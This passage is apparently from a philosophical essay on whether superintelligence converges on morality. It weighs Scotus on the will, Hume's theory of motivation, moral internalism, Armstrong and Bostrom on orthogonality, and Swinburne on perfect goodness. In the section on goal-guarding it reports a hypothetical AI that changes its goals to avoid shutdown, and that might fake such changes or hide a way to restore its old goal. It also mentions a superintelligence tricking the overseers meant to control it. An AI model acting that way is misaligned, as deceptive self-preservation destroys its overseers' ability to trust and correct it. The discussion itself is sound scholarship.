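The angel with only the affection for advantage satisfies the strong reading of premise 5, since it necessarily wills whatever its intellect judges best for it. Scotus uses this angel to show what a will would be like without freedom. If God added the affection for justice, the angel could act justly, but its will would no longer have to follow its intellect. The convergence argument needs an agent that cares about justice and whose will always follows its intellect's judgement, and neither version of the angel meets both conditions.

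Scotus altered Anselm's theory considerably. Schumacher traces much of his version to Alexander of Hales and John of La Rochelle, Franciscans who taught at Paris in the 1230s. Dowd, in *And Thy Neighbor as Thyself*, reads Anselm's affections as roughly selfish and moral motivation and finds that Scotus changed what they are. Williams compares three versions of Scotus's discussion and concludes that by the Paris lectures only Anselm's names for the affections remain. In those lectures, the affection for advantage is the will considered as an appetite that follows the intellect, and the affection for justice is the same will considered as free.

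Anselm's account allowed a mind to have a will and lack justice, but on Scotus's later account nothing with a will could lack the affection for justice, because that affection is the will's own freedom. A machine that could only pursue whatever its calculations ranked highest would have no will in this sense, however much it knew. So a Scotist who accepted that the machine had an intellect would have to deny either that it was so constrained or that every intellect comes with a will (premise 2).

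### Why the will is the rational power

Aristotle distinguished rational powers, which can produce opposite results, from powers that produce only one. Fire can only heat, but a doctor can use medical knowledge to cure or to harm. In his *Questions on the Metaphysics* (book IX, question 15), Scotus instead draws the distinction between nature and will. A natural power acts as fully as it can unless something hinders it. A will determines itself, and can act or refrain from acting, or do one thing or its opposite.

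By this test the intellect is a natural power. Someone who understands a proof has to accept it, as Henry of Ghent also pointed out. The doctor's knowledge covers both curing and poisoning, but knowledge alone cannot determine which the doctor will do. Scotus concludes that the intellect is rational only in a qualified sense, because it shows the will the alternatives. As *On Truth, the Truth of Existence and the Existence of Truth* puts it, he holds that "the will alone is fully rational".

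Scotus calls the will rational because it can go either way in the light of reasons. This sounds odd today, since people usually call someone irrational for ignoring what their intellect tells them. But Scotus is not praising such choices, and someone who accepts his definition can still say that a will acts badly when it goes against right reason.

It also gives him an answer to Godfrey of Fontaines, who argued that a will equally open to two options could not move itself to choose one. Scotus distinguishes two ways of being open. Wax can take many shapes because it has no particular shape of its own, so something else has to give it one, whereas a will can choose either option because it has more than enough power for both, so it needs nothing else to complete it. He thinks the only answer to why the will chose this option is that it is a will, just as the only answer to why heat warms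 things is that it is heat.

Godfrey could say that this restates the difficulty without resolving it. Heat always warms, so its nature explains the result, but having enough power for both options does not explain why the will chose the one it did. Scotus also appeals to experience, claiming that people who will something notice that they could have refrained or willed the opposite. A determinist can reply that people notice only that they are unaware of what made them choose.

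Scotus requires more for freedom than Aquinas does. For Aquinas, as Williams reads him, the patient who takes her medicine is free because she may later see it differently and refuse. Scotus holds that she must be able to refuse at the moment she takes it, without seeing it any differently. Historians have treated this requirement as a turning point in theories of possibility. Marenbon, in *Robert Grosseteste, Peter John Olivi and John Duns Scotus on Freedom*, argues that it instead belongs to a new view of what free will requires, which Grosseteste and Olivi had anticipated.

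For Scotus, the will's freedom extends even to happiness. In *Ordinatio I/D1/Q4*, he asks whether the will must enjoy its ultimate end once the intellect has grasped it. He first sets out an argument that it must, based on the Persian philosopher Avicenna's claim that pleasure is the joining of a thing with what suits it. According to this argument, the will must enjoy the end because the end always suits it.

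Scotus denies that the will must enjoy the end whenever a person thinks of it. He argues that if it had to, it would also have to keep the person thinking of the end for as long as possible, but people turn their minds to other things all the time. Aquinas drew only the weaker conclusion that a person can avoid willing happiness by not thinking about it.

Scotus accepts that nobody can reject happiness as such or want misery for its own sake. But he holds that a person can see that a course would bring happiness and refrain from willing it, without willing anything against it. A person can also reject ordinary goods. If Scotus is right, a superintelligence could understand perfectly that sparing us was best and still not will to spare us, without first finding some drawback in it.

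Scotus may have thought that the will rarely uses this freedom. In his Gifford Lectures, the philosopher Alexander Broadie argues that Scotus sees the will "as always, or almost always, acting as intellect directs", and considers this hardly voluntarism. *Duns Escoto y la voluntad* also treats the label "voluntarist" as a distortion. If "almost always" is right, better judgement would usually produce better choices, which is the weak reading of premise 5. But Scotus would still deny that it could guarantee them, and a single exception might be enough for a very powerful mind to do great harm.

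### How much of the moral law reason could derive

Scotus also gives a reason to doubt premise 4. In *Ordinatio* III, distinction 37, he asks whether the Ten Commandments belong to natural law. He counts a precept as natural law in the strict sense only if it is true by virtue of its terms or follows from precepts that are. Not even God could make such a precept false.

Very few commandments pass this test. Williams illustrates this with Scotus's treatment of the Sabbath commandment. "God is to be worshipped on Saturday" is not a necessary truth, and it is no longer true for Christians, who worship on Sundays. Even "God is to be worshipped at some time or other" does not follow from the idea of God. That idea does entail that one must not hate God, be irreverent towards him or worship anything else as God.

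The commandments about how to treat other people, including the one against killing, are natural law only in a looser sense. Scotus calls them "highly consonant" with the necessary precepts. He illustrates this with private property. Peace does not strictly require it, since a group could hold everything in common and still live peacefully. But private property fits well with peace because most people look after their own things better than shared ones.

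Scotus thinks the commandments about other people depend on God's free choice, because they are not necessary truths. Williams compares them with the existence of animals. There are elephants and no unicorns because God willed it so, and for the same reason people have a duty to honour their parents but not their cousins. God may have had reasons for his choice, but on Williams's reading no reason fully explains it. Scotus accepts that if God revoked the commandment against killing, it would be permissible to kill an innocent person.

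He supports this with an argument about God's mind. Suppose that, before God willed anything, his intellect knew that he ought to do a certain thing. God would have to will it, because his will would be wrong if it departed from that knowledge, and God's will cannot be wrong. The same would hold for everything else he wills, so he would not be free. Scotus concludes that God's intellect does not know what to do until his will has chosen.

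If this is right, a superintelligence could not derive the rule against killing from self-evident principles. It could work out that the rule fits well with the love of God, and a greater intellect would presumably see this more clearly, but to be sure that the rule held, it would also have to learn what God had decided. This is also a problem for premise 6, because whether exterminating humanity is wrong would depend on God's will, not on anything the machine could learn by studying human nature.

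Readers who do not believe in God have no reason to accept Scotus's explanation, but they may still think that some moral truths do not follow from self-evident ones. Bentham's Bulldog expects a machine that knows calculus to find moral truths too, but the comparison with calculus would not apply to such truths.

### Williams and his opponents

Scholars disagree about how arbitrary Scotus thought the moral law was. Allan Wolter, who translated many of Scotus's ethical writings, complains in *Scotus' Ethics* that short accounts of Scotus dwell on God's will and hide how rational his approach to morality is. He cites an encyclopedia article that dismissed Scotus's ethics in one sentence, concluding that natural reason has no access to moral truth.

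Williams thinks that scholars like Wolter have tried to rescue Scotus from a view he really held. Ingham disagrees in *Letting Scotus Speak for Himself* (2001). She describes Williams as holding that Scotus was not a moderate voluntarist and that he thought both God and human beings have libertarian freedom. She stresses that Scotus calls the will a rational power and thinks the commandments about our neighbours accord with right reason. *The ethics and voluntarism of John Duns Scotus*, a doctoral dissertation, denies that Scotus thought God's commands were arbitrary. It also argues that people can support many moral beliefs by considering the concepts involved or by relying on testimony.

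The plainer texts support Williams, since a mild reading is hard to reconcile with the claim that killing an innocent person could be permissible. But his opponents are right that "highly consonant" has to mean something. If God could as easily have commanded murder as forbidden it, it is unclear in what sense the actual commandment fits better.

The two sides also disagree about the object of the affection for justice. On the usual reading, which Wolter shares, it inclines a person to love things according to their own worth and not for their benefit to that person. Williams rejects this reading in *How Scotus Separates Morality from Happiness* (1995). He takes the affection for justice to be an inclination to obey the moral law, whether or not obeying it makes a person happier or more perfect.

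On Wolter's reading, a machine with an affection for justice that understood what human beings are worth would be inclined to love them for it, and the more it understood, the more it would find in them to love. This is the closest Scotus comes to supporting the convergence argument, although the machine could still follow its affection for advantage. On Williams's reading, the machine would be inclined to obey God, and it would not learn what God had commanded by understanding human beings better.

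### Whether wanting justice is already wanting a good

A Thomist can object that Scotus needs only one inclination, because justice is itself a good. Someone who wants justice wants it as something good, so the will has a single object, the good in general. On this view, what Scotus calls two affections are one inclination toward two things a person may find good.

Modern scholars have had much the same argument about Anselm, who writes that nobody wills anything without regarding it as an advantage in some way. Haratine reports that Katherin Rogers and Tomas Ekenberg conclude from this remark that, for Anselm, people want justice because it benefits them. Haratine replies that Anselm was discussing the angel that has only the will for happiness, so the remark describes what that angel wants by nature. Anselm also defines justice as uprightness of will that a person keeps for its own sake,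 so a just person may well benefit from being just without being just for the sake of that benefit.

Haratine's distinction helps Scotus too, but it does not refute the Thomist, who can agree that people want justice for its own sake and still say that they want it as good. So premise 3 stands. Scotus need not deny it, because he disputes the further claim that the will must prefer whichever good the intellect ranks higher. Justice and advantage could both be goods whether or not that claim is true.

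A better Thomist reply is that Scotus's description of the one-affection angel wrongly assumes that an appetite which follows the intellect must be self-centred. Aquinas thinks that any part of a whole naturally loves the whole more than itself. For example, a person raises a hand to protect the body from a blow, and a good citizen risks death for the community. Aquinas infers that angels and human beings naturally love God, the good of the whole universe, more than themselves. On this view, an angel without a separate affection for justice would still care about something beyond its own happiness.

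This reply weakens Scotus's case, because the angel's selfishness no longer follows from its lack of freedom alone. It is less useful for premise 6, because although the hand protects the body, the body may also sacrifice a hand to save itself. A machine that loved the good of the whole might likewise judge that the whole would be better without us. Aquinas himself says that a person's will needs the virtue of justice to want a neighbour's good, which is fairly close to Scotus's view.

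### How close the angel comes to the paperclip maximizer

Scotus's angel with only the affection for advantage has a great intellect, in the full sense of one that grasps what things are, but it cares only about its own good. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can use this angel against a Thomist who says that the paperclip maximizer is possible only because it is a mere planner without such an intellect.

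The angel's nature gives it its final goal, which is its own perfection, so the example doesn't show that a mind could have more or less any final goal. If the angel made paperclips because it falsely believed they would perfect it, it would stop on learning the truth, so it is closer to Aquinas's miser than to Bostrom's maximizer. Among minds like the angel, greater knowledge would make goals more similar, as the convergence argument predicts, but those goals would be selfish.

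A will with both affections is closer to what Bostrom describes in one respect, since it can choose justice or advantage however intelligent the agent is. But it chooses between two general aims, not among all possible ones, and its makers could not determine its choice in advance by design. Scotus's theory also implies nothing about which choice is more likely, though medieval theologians generally thought that most of the angels had chosen well.

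Scotus's account implies that such a choice need not be final. *The Angelic Will* contrasts him with Aquinas, who held that an angel's free will is flexible before it chooses but not afterwards. Scotus thought the demons could have repented after each of their early sins, and he attributed their eventual obstinacy to a decree of God. If a machine's will resembled an angel's, then on Aquinas's view a single choice might settle its character. On Scotus's view, the machine could still turn against us after years of good conduct, but it could also turn back.

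The one-affection angel might still behave well for selfish reasons. Thomists hold that wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer, so a perfectly informed selfish mind would avoid it. For Scotus, just action is not necessarily connected to final happiness, because the connection depends on what God has freely decided to reward. An angel that knew of God's decision would have a reason to treat others justly, but only as a means to its own happiness.

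## Humean motivation and moral internalism

Scotus thought the will could go against the intellect because the will has inclinations of its own. David Hume went further and held that reason gives people no inclinations at all. If he was right, premise 5 fails, because a machine could judge that sparing people was best and have no wish to spare them. Even if premise 4 is true, moral knowledge would then not change what the machine wanted.

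### Hume's claim

Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason alone never moves anyone to act. People use reason either to compare ideas, as in mathematics, or to find out what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and without that wish the sum would not move him to act. People who care about neither a cause nor its effect have no interest in knowing that one produces the other.

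Hume also denies that reason can oppose a desire. A desire, like thirst, doesn't represent the world as a belief does, so it cannot conflict with any truth. People can call a desire unreasonable only if it rests on a false belief, either about whether something exists or about how to get what one wants. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops wanting it when he learns that it isn't. Without such a mistake, Hume thinks reason has nothing to correct. He says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, and that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

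Aquinas's miser resembles Hume's man who wants a fruit because he wrongly believes it tastes good, since the miser's love of money also rests on a mistake. The paperclip maximizer is more like Hume's person who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched. On Hume's view, nothing the maximizer learned could show that it should want something else.

### Directions of fit

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Hume's view of motivation is probably still dominant. In its modern form, the view is that a belief cannot motivate anyone without a desire. The most sophisticated argument for it is that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit". A person whose belief doesn't match the facts should change the belief, but a person whose desire doesn't match them can keep the desire and try to change the facts.

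In Anscombe's *Intention*, a man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases differ from the man's list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if they differ from the detective's list, the mistake is in that list. Humeans compare desires to the man's list and beliefs to the detective's, and infer that no state of mind can be both, so believing that an act is right cannot include wanting to do it.

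Margaret Little replies that one state of mind could have both directions of fit if each concerned a different thing. A virtuous person might believe that someone ought to get help and, in the same state of mind, want that person to get it. Examples do not settle the dispute. Two people may believe they have a duty to give to famine relief, yet only one sends a cheque. Humeans say the other lacks a desire, while their opponents say the other has different background beliefs or a competing motive.

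Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, argues that people never act without a desire, and that reasoning can change their desires only if it starts from another desire. He argues that this explains human action and feeling more simply than rival theories do. But he defends the theory only for human beings and does not think it holds for every possible agent. A non-human mind might therefore be moved by belief alone, so showing that a superintelligence could have any goal requires a further argument.

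### Bostrom's fallbacks

Bostrom notes that Hume's theory would remove one objection to the orthogonality thesis, that enough intelligence would lead to certain beliefs and those beliefs would lead to certain motives. But he thinks the thesis could survive even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, and he gives three ways it could.

An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs made it want. Such a machine would want to spare people to some extent but would want paperclips more. This possibility conflicts with premise 5, although Aquinas describes something close to it in his account of malice, in which a man knows that a deal is unjust but loves money more than justice.

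Alternatively, intelligence might grow without limit and never produce the beliefs that motivate, which conflicts with premise 4. In *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant points out that Bostrom need only say that a superintelligence might lack true beliefs on the subjects we care about. This is harder to refute than the claim that it would lack true beliefs altogether.

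Finally, engineers might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire. The participant finds this hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as corresponding. A Thomist can accept that such a system is possible, since it would have neither intellect nor will. But its builders could direct it toward any goal, and the convergence argument would not apply to it.

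Bostrom does not try to show that any of these possibilities is actual, but because of them his opponent must do more than refute Hume.

### Building an agent with any goal

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong argues that agents with almost any goal could exist and that people could build them. He measures intelligence by how effectively an agent achieves its goals, and sets aside whether objective moral truths exist. He allows much the same exceptions as Bostrom.

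Armstrong starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can maximize any reward signal about as well as any agent could. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines an agent with similar powers designing a machine that could exist in our world and would share the agent's goal. Anyone who thinks a certain goal is impossible for an intelligent machine must hold that this designer would fail. They must also hold that a human society would fail, even with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive, such as a powerful being's threat to destroy everyone unless they succeeded.

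If a machine has a separate utility function, a rule for scoring outcomes, engineers can easily replace the rule and leave the planning as it was. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values, as classical decision theory does. People may well lack that separation, but Armstrong's argument doesn't require them to have it. Someone with a gun to their head will use all their skill for a purpose they do not share. Armstrong suggests building both the coercer and the coerced into one machine, with a simple part that measures progress towards the goal and punishes a cleverer part for falling short.

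For superintelligence, Armstrong imagines an oracle that accurately predicts the results of different actions. Engineers could connect it to an ordinary machine whose goal was to make paperclips. The machine would query the oracle for the action that would produce the most paperclips and then perform it, so together they would be a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who denies that such a maximizer is possible must also deny that such an oracle is possible. Armstrong finds that odd, since any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

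Armstrong's construction assumes an oracle that answers whoever asks. A Thomist could reply that an oracle with a true intellect would also have a will, and might refuse to help. But if a system without an intellect could predict well enough, the construction would work, and Aquinas's theory of the will would be no objection to it. Armstrong also describes a committee of human-level machines that keeps a superintelligence working towards a chosen goal, though he admits this would fail if the superintelligence could trick any overseer.

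### When moral knowledge would be enough

On Hume's theory, knowing what is right does not by itself make someone want it, but many philosophers reject this theory. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), Häggström tests Bostrom's claims from four directions, including moral realism, and finds the criticisms "far from conclusive". He sets out the argument from moral realism again in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a reply to two philosophers who think a superintelligence would also be able to reason about its goals.

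Häggström's argument has three conditions:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them. Häggström calls this "moral cognitivism", although philosophers usually use that name for the view that moral judgements can be true or false.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them acts on them. This is his version of moral internalism.

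Together these claims entail that a superintelligence would act morally. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds, but accepts that if it did, the paperclip maximizer would give up its goal, unless morality favoured paperclips, which is unlikely.

The condition about learning moral truths has the same role in the argument as premise 4, and the condition about acting on them has the same role as premise 5.

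Häggström's internalism is much stronger than the usual kind. Contemporary internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation, which other desires can outweigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers now apparently all reject the idea that moral motivation is ordinarily overriding. If we assume only the usual kind of internalism, the argument shows only that a superintelligence would have some motivation to treat us well, which a stronger desire for paperclips could outweigh.

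### The amoralist

Dung points out that the premises of this argument are fairly popular. He cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which 65.35 per cent of metaethicists (specialists in the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41.18 per cent internalism, and 44.80 per cent externalism, the view that moral judgement need not motivate. Philosophers in general were also about evenly divided between internalism and externalism, at 41.01 and 39.33 per cent of 1,429 respondents, according to PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*.

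If the metaethicists' answers to the two questions were independent, about 27 per cent would accept both realism and internalism. The true share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, moral realists are more likely than others to be externalists. Popularity is also weak evidence when experts are so evenly divided.

Internalism draws on our tendency to judge whether someone really thinks an act is right by whether they are motivated to do it (Bromwich 2013). The standard objection is the amoralist, a person who talks expertly about morality but is completely unmoved by it. An amoralist might give good moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it.

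Externalists think the amoralist sincerely judges that some acts are wrong and doesn't care. Internalists deny that the judgement is sincere. They may compare the amoralist to a criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells a court that he knows he did "wrong". The criminal means that he did what other people call wrong, without judging it wrong himself.

Dung grants a strong form of internalism but argues that it does not make a superintelligence safe. He takes internalism to be a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what minds will do. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

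A defender of the argument could object that a superintelligence ought to know the moral truth, and this machine does not. Dung answers that the machine lacks only the motivation, which has nothing to do with intelligence. This is convincing if internalism is a rule about which beliefs to call moral. It is less convincing against philosophers such as John McDowell, who hold that a virtuous person's full understanding of a situation is itself enough to move them. On their view, the amoralist has failed to understand something that a better mind might understand.

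McDowell's view is close to premise 5, but the understanding he describes is part of a whole outlook on how to live. Aquinas would call this understanding prudence, and he thought nobody could have it without good desires. A planner probably doesn't need prudence.

Some evidence comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. The philosopher Adina Roskies describes them as scoring normally on intelligence tests and reasoning about morality at a normal level. But they often fail to act on their moral judgements, and they lack the usual bodily response to emotionally charged stimuli. Roskies considers them counterexamples to internalism. Her critics reply that the patients lack moral concepts, use moral words without sincerely judging, or are motivated after all. If either of the first two replies is right, the patients support Dung's view, since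 they kept their intelligence after losing real moral judgement.

Dung accepts that intelligence and moral understanding may be connected. In a short summary of his article, he repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. Armstrong lists scientists who behaved badly, among them the physicist Philipp Lenard and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. Neither the observation nor the list proves much, and many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had little choice. Even a strong connection would support only premise 4, whereas Dung objects to the step from understanding morality to caring about it.

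*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) distinguishes moral intention from moral motivation, and argues that an AI could intend to act morally without any of the feelings or desires that push people to do so. But something would still have to explain why it intended to act morally rather than to make paperclips.

### Why an agent would guard its goal

Dung's football example suggests that a machine that knew the moral truth would not normally reconsider what it wants most, even though people sometimes do. Häggström explains why the machine would judge a new goal by its old one. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and while a paperclip maximizer is still deciding whether to preserve ecosystems instead, its only standard is the number of paperclips.

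Bostrom still expects an intelligent agent to change its subordinate goals often, as it learns more about how to achieve its final goals. He also lists cases where an agent might change a final goal. It might want to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Part of the goal might take more memory to store than it was worth. Or other agents might be able to see its goals and treat it accordingly.

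Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that a change of goal usually makes sense only if the agent expects the change to serve its old goal, cares how others will treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe.

In one of their examples, an AI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has, it will have nothing to gain by rewarding her. She foresees this and treats it badly. If the AI changed its goals so that it hated breaking its word, and let Alice see the change, she would trust it and it would be better off by the standard of its original goals.

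Such a change can last. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer that gives weight to human flourishing so that its makers will not switch it off. When it later becomes strong enough to kill everyone, it no longer wants to. But they also expect agents to fake such changes, or to hide a mechanism that will restore the old goal.

A series of goal changes can also leave an agent with goals it would never have chosen at the start. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each gives equal weight to both products. Then they meet a powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new standard, peace and a great many thumbtacks are worth the loss of all the paperclips, so they agree, and the former paperclip maximizer now wants to get rid of paperclips.

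Miller and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality thesis fails if it means that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, but survives if it means that almost every such combination is possible in some environment. Their exceptions to the stronger version give little support to the convergence argument, since the agents change their goals to influence others, not because they have learned what is good. An agent much more powerful than everyone around it would have no such reason to change.

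### A will for the good as such

A Thomist can accept part of Hume's view, since Aquinas also distinguishes knowing a good from wanting it. But Hume thinks people have many particular desires, which reason helps them satisfy. Aquinas thinks the will inclines to good as such, so judging something to be good always gives a person something to want.

Hume comes close to this idea when he includes a "general appetite to good, and aversion to evil" among the "calm" passions, which people mistake for reason because they cause so little disturbance. By "good" he usually means pleasure. If a machine instead had a general appetite for what is truly good, learning what was good would change its particular desires, much as learning about the fruit changed the man's. This would satisfy even Sinhababu's strict condition, because the reasoning would start from a desire.

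For Hume this appetite is one passion among many that human beings happen to have, and the others often override it. Aquinas thinks every being with an intellect has it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about premise 2, and someone could accept both the modern Humean theory and premise 5.

The Thomist's best evidence is that people deliberate about what their final good consists in. The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau describes a woman who thinks she wants to be a lawyer. She goes to law school, finds that her courses don't interest her, and discovers during a summer job that she loves carpentry. She treated her ambition as something she could be wrong about. If becoming a lawyer had been her final goal in Bostrom's sense, she would have asked only which choice made her more likely to become one.

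A Humean can say that she had other desires all along, perhaps to please her parents or earn a good salary, and that the summer taught her more about what would satisfy her. Bostrom similarly suggests that people let their final goals drift partly because they don't know exactly what those goals are. He adds that people sometimes change the goals themselves, as when someone decides to have a child and expects to come to value the child for its own sake.

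Häggström goes further and treats the human search for a final goal as a symptom of confusion. He thinks the paperclip maximizer understands its final goal clearly, while we don't understand ours, and that its nearest human parallel is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The comparison helps the Thomist, since few people think the addict understands his own good better than someone who stops to reconsider. Häggström could reply that the addict at least knows what he wants. Either way, the evidence concerns human beings, who might deliberate like this just to balance many conflicting desires, whereas a machine with a single desire would have nothing to balance.

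The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier.

A Thomist can accept this description and say that it fits everyone who has a will, including the miser.

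Häggström later admitted that his answer to Lindenfors was somewhat circular, because it assumed that stable final goals like the maximizer's are possible. The Thomist assumes they are impossible for anything with an intellect, so the thought experiment can't settle the disagreement.

Suppose someone gives each kind of machine a sound argument that paperclips are worthless. Armstrong's combination of planner and oracle could accept the argument and go on making paperclips, because nothing in its design connects such conclusions to its actions. A machine with a will would have a reason to stop, and no reason to protect its interest in paperclips from criticism. It still might not stop, because it could turn its attention away from the argument.

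Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, also describes a possibility between the orthogonality thesis and his Tall Order. A machine revising its goals might settle on one of several sets of goals, depending on which goals it started with. Engineers would then have to choose starting goals that led to good final ones. Aquinas's angels are a partial parallel, since they all wanted happiness by nature but settled permanently on opposite sides after a single choice.

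## Omniscience, perfect freedom and perfect goodness

Humeans think that knowledge alone cannot make an agent good, because people act on desires that their knowledge did not give them. In *The Coherence of Theism* (revised edition, 1993), the philosopher of religion Richard Swinburne argues that an agent without such desires, who knew everything and was influenced only by reasons, would have to be perfectly good. He has God in mind, but his argument depends only on the agent's knowledge and freedom. It is therefore the best available case that knowledge makes an agent good, at least when only reasons influence the agent.

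### Swinburne's argument

Swinburne thinks a person chooses freely if nothing fully explains the choice. Causes outside the person's control can still influence a free choice. A tired prisoner is more likely to confess to a crime if his captors promise to let him sleep. Swinburne calls an agent perfectly free if no such cause influences its choices at all. His argument then runs:

- A perfectly free agent always does what it judges best overall.
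- An omniscient agent judges truly which act is best overall.
- The morally best act is the one that is best overall, taking every reason into account.
- So an omniscient and perfectly free agent always does the morally best act, if there is one, and never does a bad one.

The claim about perfectly free agents is premise 5 restricted to an ideal case. Swinburne defends it by arguing that recognising a reason to do something involves being inclined to do it, other things being equal. Suppose a man says that it would be better overall to go home than to go to the cinema, and then goes to the cinema. Swinburne thinks that the man was lying, had changed his mind, or was influenced by something other than reasons, such as a desire. No such influence can act on a perfectly free agent. Swinburne therefore considers it incoherent to suppose that such an agent sincerely judges it better overall to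 go home but goes to the cinema.

The claim about omniscient agents holds only if there are moral truths to know. Swinburne holds that an act is wrong because of its ordinary features, such as causing pain, so any act with exactly the same features must be wrong too. He concludes that the basic principles of morality are necessary truths, like those of mathematics. People disagree about these principles, but he replies that philosophers also disagree about what is logically possible, and that mathematicians worked for two centuries on Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes) without settling it.

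In *God's Moral Goodness* (2022), Swinburne adds that believing one act better than another entails having a stronger motivation to do it. He holds that people fail to do what they think best only because they yield to "unchosen inclinations of a non-rational kind".

### Bowen's correction

In *Swinburne on the Perfect Goodness of God*, Bowen (2012) published an email exchange with Swinburne about a gap in Swinburne's argument. Swinburne had defined a perfectly good person as one who always does the best act when there is one, but his premises seemed to show only that the agent does good acts.

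Swinburne agreed that he needed a stronger premise, namely that the agent must do what it believes is the best act, one of the equal best if several tie, or a good act if there is no best. There may be no best act for God because, if solar systems are good, he could always do better by creating one more. Swinburne accepted Bowen's revised version of the argument.

In a later post, *The Perfect Goodness of God*, Bowen wrote out the derivation step by step and then doubted whether it proved that omniscience and perfect freedom entail goodness, because the same method of proof can connect unrelated statements, such as that zebras have stripes and that triangles have three sides. But his derivation uses the agent's knowledge to establish what it believes and its freedom to establish what it does, so the conclusion is related to the starting point. The premise that a perfectly free agent does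 what it believes best is much more open to dispute.

### Whether omniscience and perfect freedom fit together

Swinburne argues that nobody could both be perfectly free and know everything, including the future. If nothing in the past influences what an agent will do, the agent has no grounds now for a belief about what it will choose. It could have grounds only if its future choices caused its present beliefs, and Swinburne thinks a cause cannot come after its effect.

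He therefore restricts omniscience. The agent knows everything that has happened or is happening, all necessary truths, and anything it has an overriding reason to bring about. It does not know its other future choices.

Gwiazda (2009), in *Richard Swinburne's argument to the simplicity of God via the infinite*, observes that this explains how Swinburne can deny in one book that a person could be both omniscient and perfectly free, and say in another that God is both. But Gwiazda argues that it damages Swinburne's case for God's existence, because that case relies on God being a very simple kind of person, and knowledge with built-in limits is less simple than unlimited knowledge.

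Gwiazda's objection does not affect the step from knowledge to goodness. If basic moral principles are necessary truths, an agent with restricted omniscience knows all of them, though its knowledge of consequences is less complete. In *Response to Papers Critiquing "God's Moral Goodness"* (2023), Swinburne says that God can predict only the probability that a free person will choose well, and may sometimes regret having given people freedom. So even an ideal agent could act for the best and see things turn out badly.

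### Whether moral reasons outweigh all others

Martin (1985), in *The Coherence of the Hypothesis of an Omnipotent, Omniscient, Free and Perfectly Evil Being*, argues that Swinburne conflates two meanings of "having a reason": having a belief, such as that an act is a duty, and having an intention, such as to do one's duty. Martin imagines a man, Jones, who believes it is his duty not to kill his brother, intends to do wrong, and kills him, without any irrational impulse. If Jones is possible, so is an all-knowing and completely free being that always does evil.

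Swinburne can reply that someone who truly recognises a reason has some inclination to act on it, which is a form of moral internalism. Martin also has to explain what attracts Jones to wrongdoing if Jones sees nothing good in it.

Mawson (2002) gives a more ordinary case in *Omnipotence and necessary moral perfection are compatible*. Mr A wants to live with Ms B, but a divorce would cost him half his assets. He takes his wife sailing, pushes her overboard and claims the insurance money. He knows that murder is wrong, and no desire overwhelms him, but he thinks his future happiness matters more.

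By Swinburne's definition, Mr A contradicts himself, because calling an act morally bad means that there is overriding reason not to do it. But Mr A could consistently say that the murder is cruel and unjust and that he still has most reason to commit it. Whether he is right then depends on how strong a reason the cruelty and injustice give him compared with his own happiness, which the definition of "moral" does not determine.

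Mawson thinks that if there is a God, Mr A is mistaken, because he cannot achieve lasting happiness without a relationship with God, and murder damages that relationship. God never faces Mr A's choice, because an omnipotent being can get whatever it reasonably wants without doing wrong. A superintelligence might well face it, since it would have limited resources and people could stand in the way of something it wanted.

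Murphy (2022), in *God is Not Best-Acting*, accepts that Swinburne's argument would succeed if there were truths about what God morally ought to do, but he denies that there are any. He thinks different agents can have different reasons, and that the usual explanations of why people must care about each other's good do not apply to God. Hobbes's followers appeal to people's vulnerability and need for one another, Hume's to human sentiments, Aristotle's to human nature, and Kant's to the idea that each of us is only one person among others. Murphy concludes that the good of creatures gives God a reason that would justify helping them but does not require him to.

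Much of what Murphy says would apply to a superintelligence, though he is not writing about machines. It might not need us, and it would not have human nature or, perhaps, human sentiments. The Kantian explanation would fare better, because a superintelligence would be one agent among others, however powerful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfect Goodness* frames the general question using Duns Scotus's distinction between perfections that are better to have whatever one is and those that suit a particular kind of thing. Webbed toes, for example, are a perfection in a frog, but a perfect being need not have them. If moral goodness also suits only particular kinds of thing, a very different agent could know everything and have no reason to be morally good.

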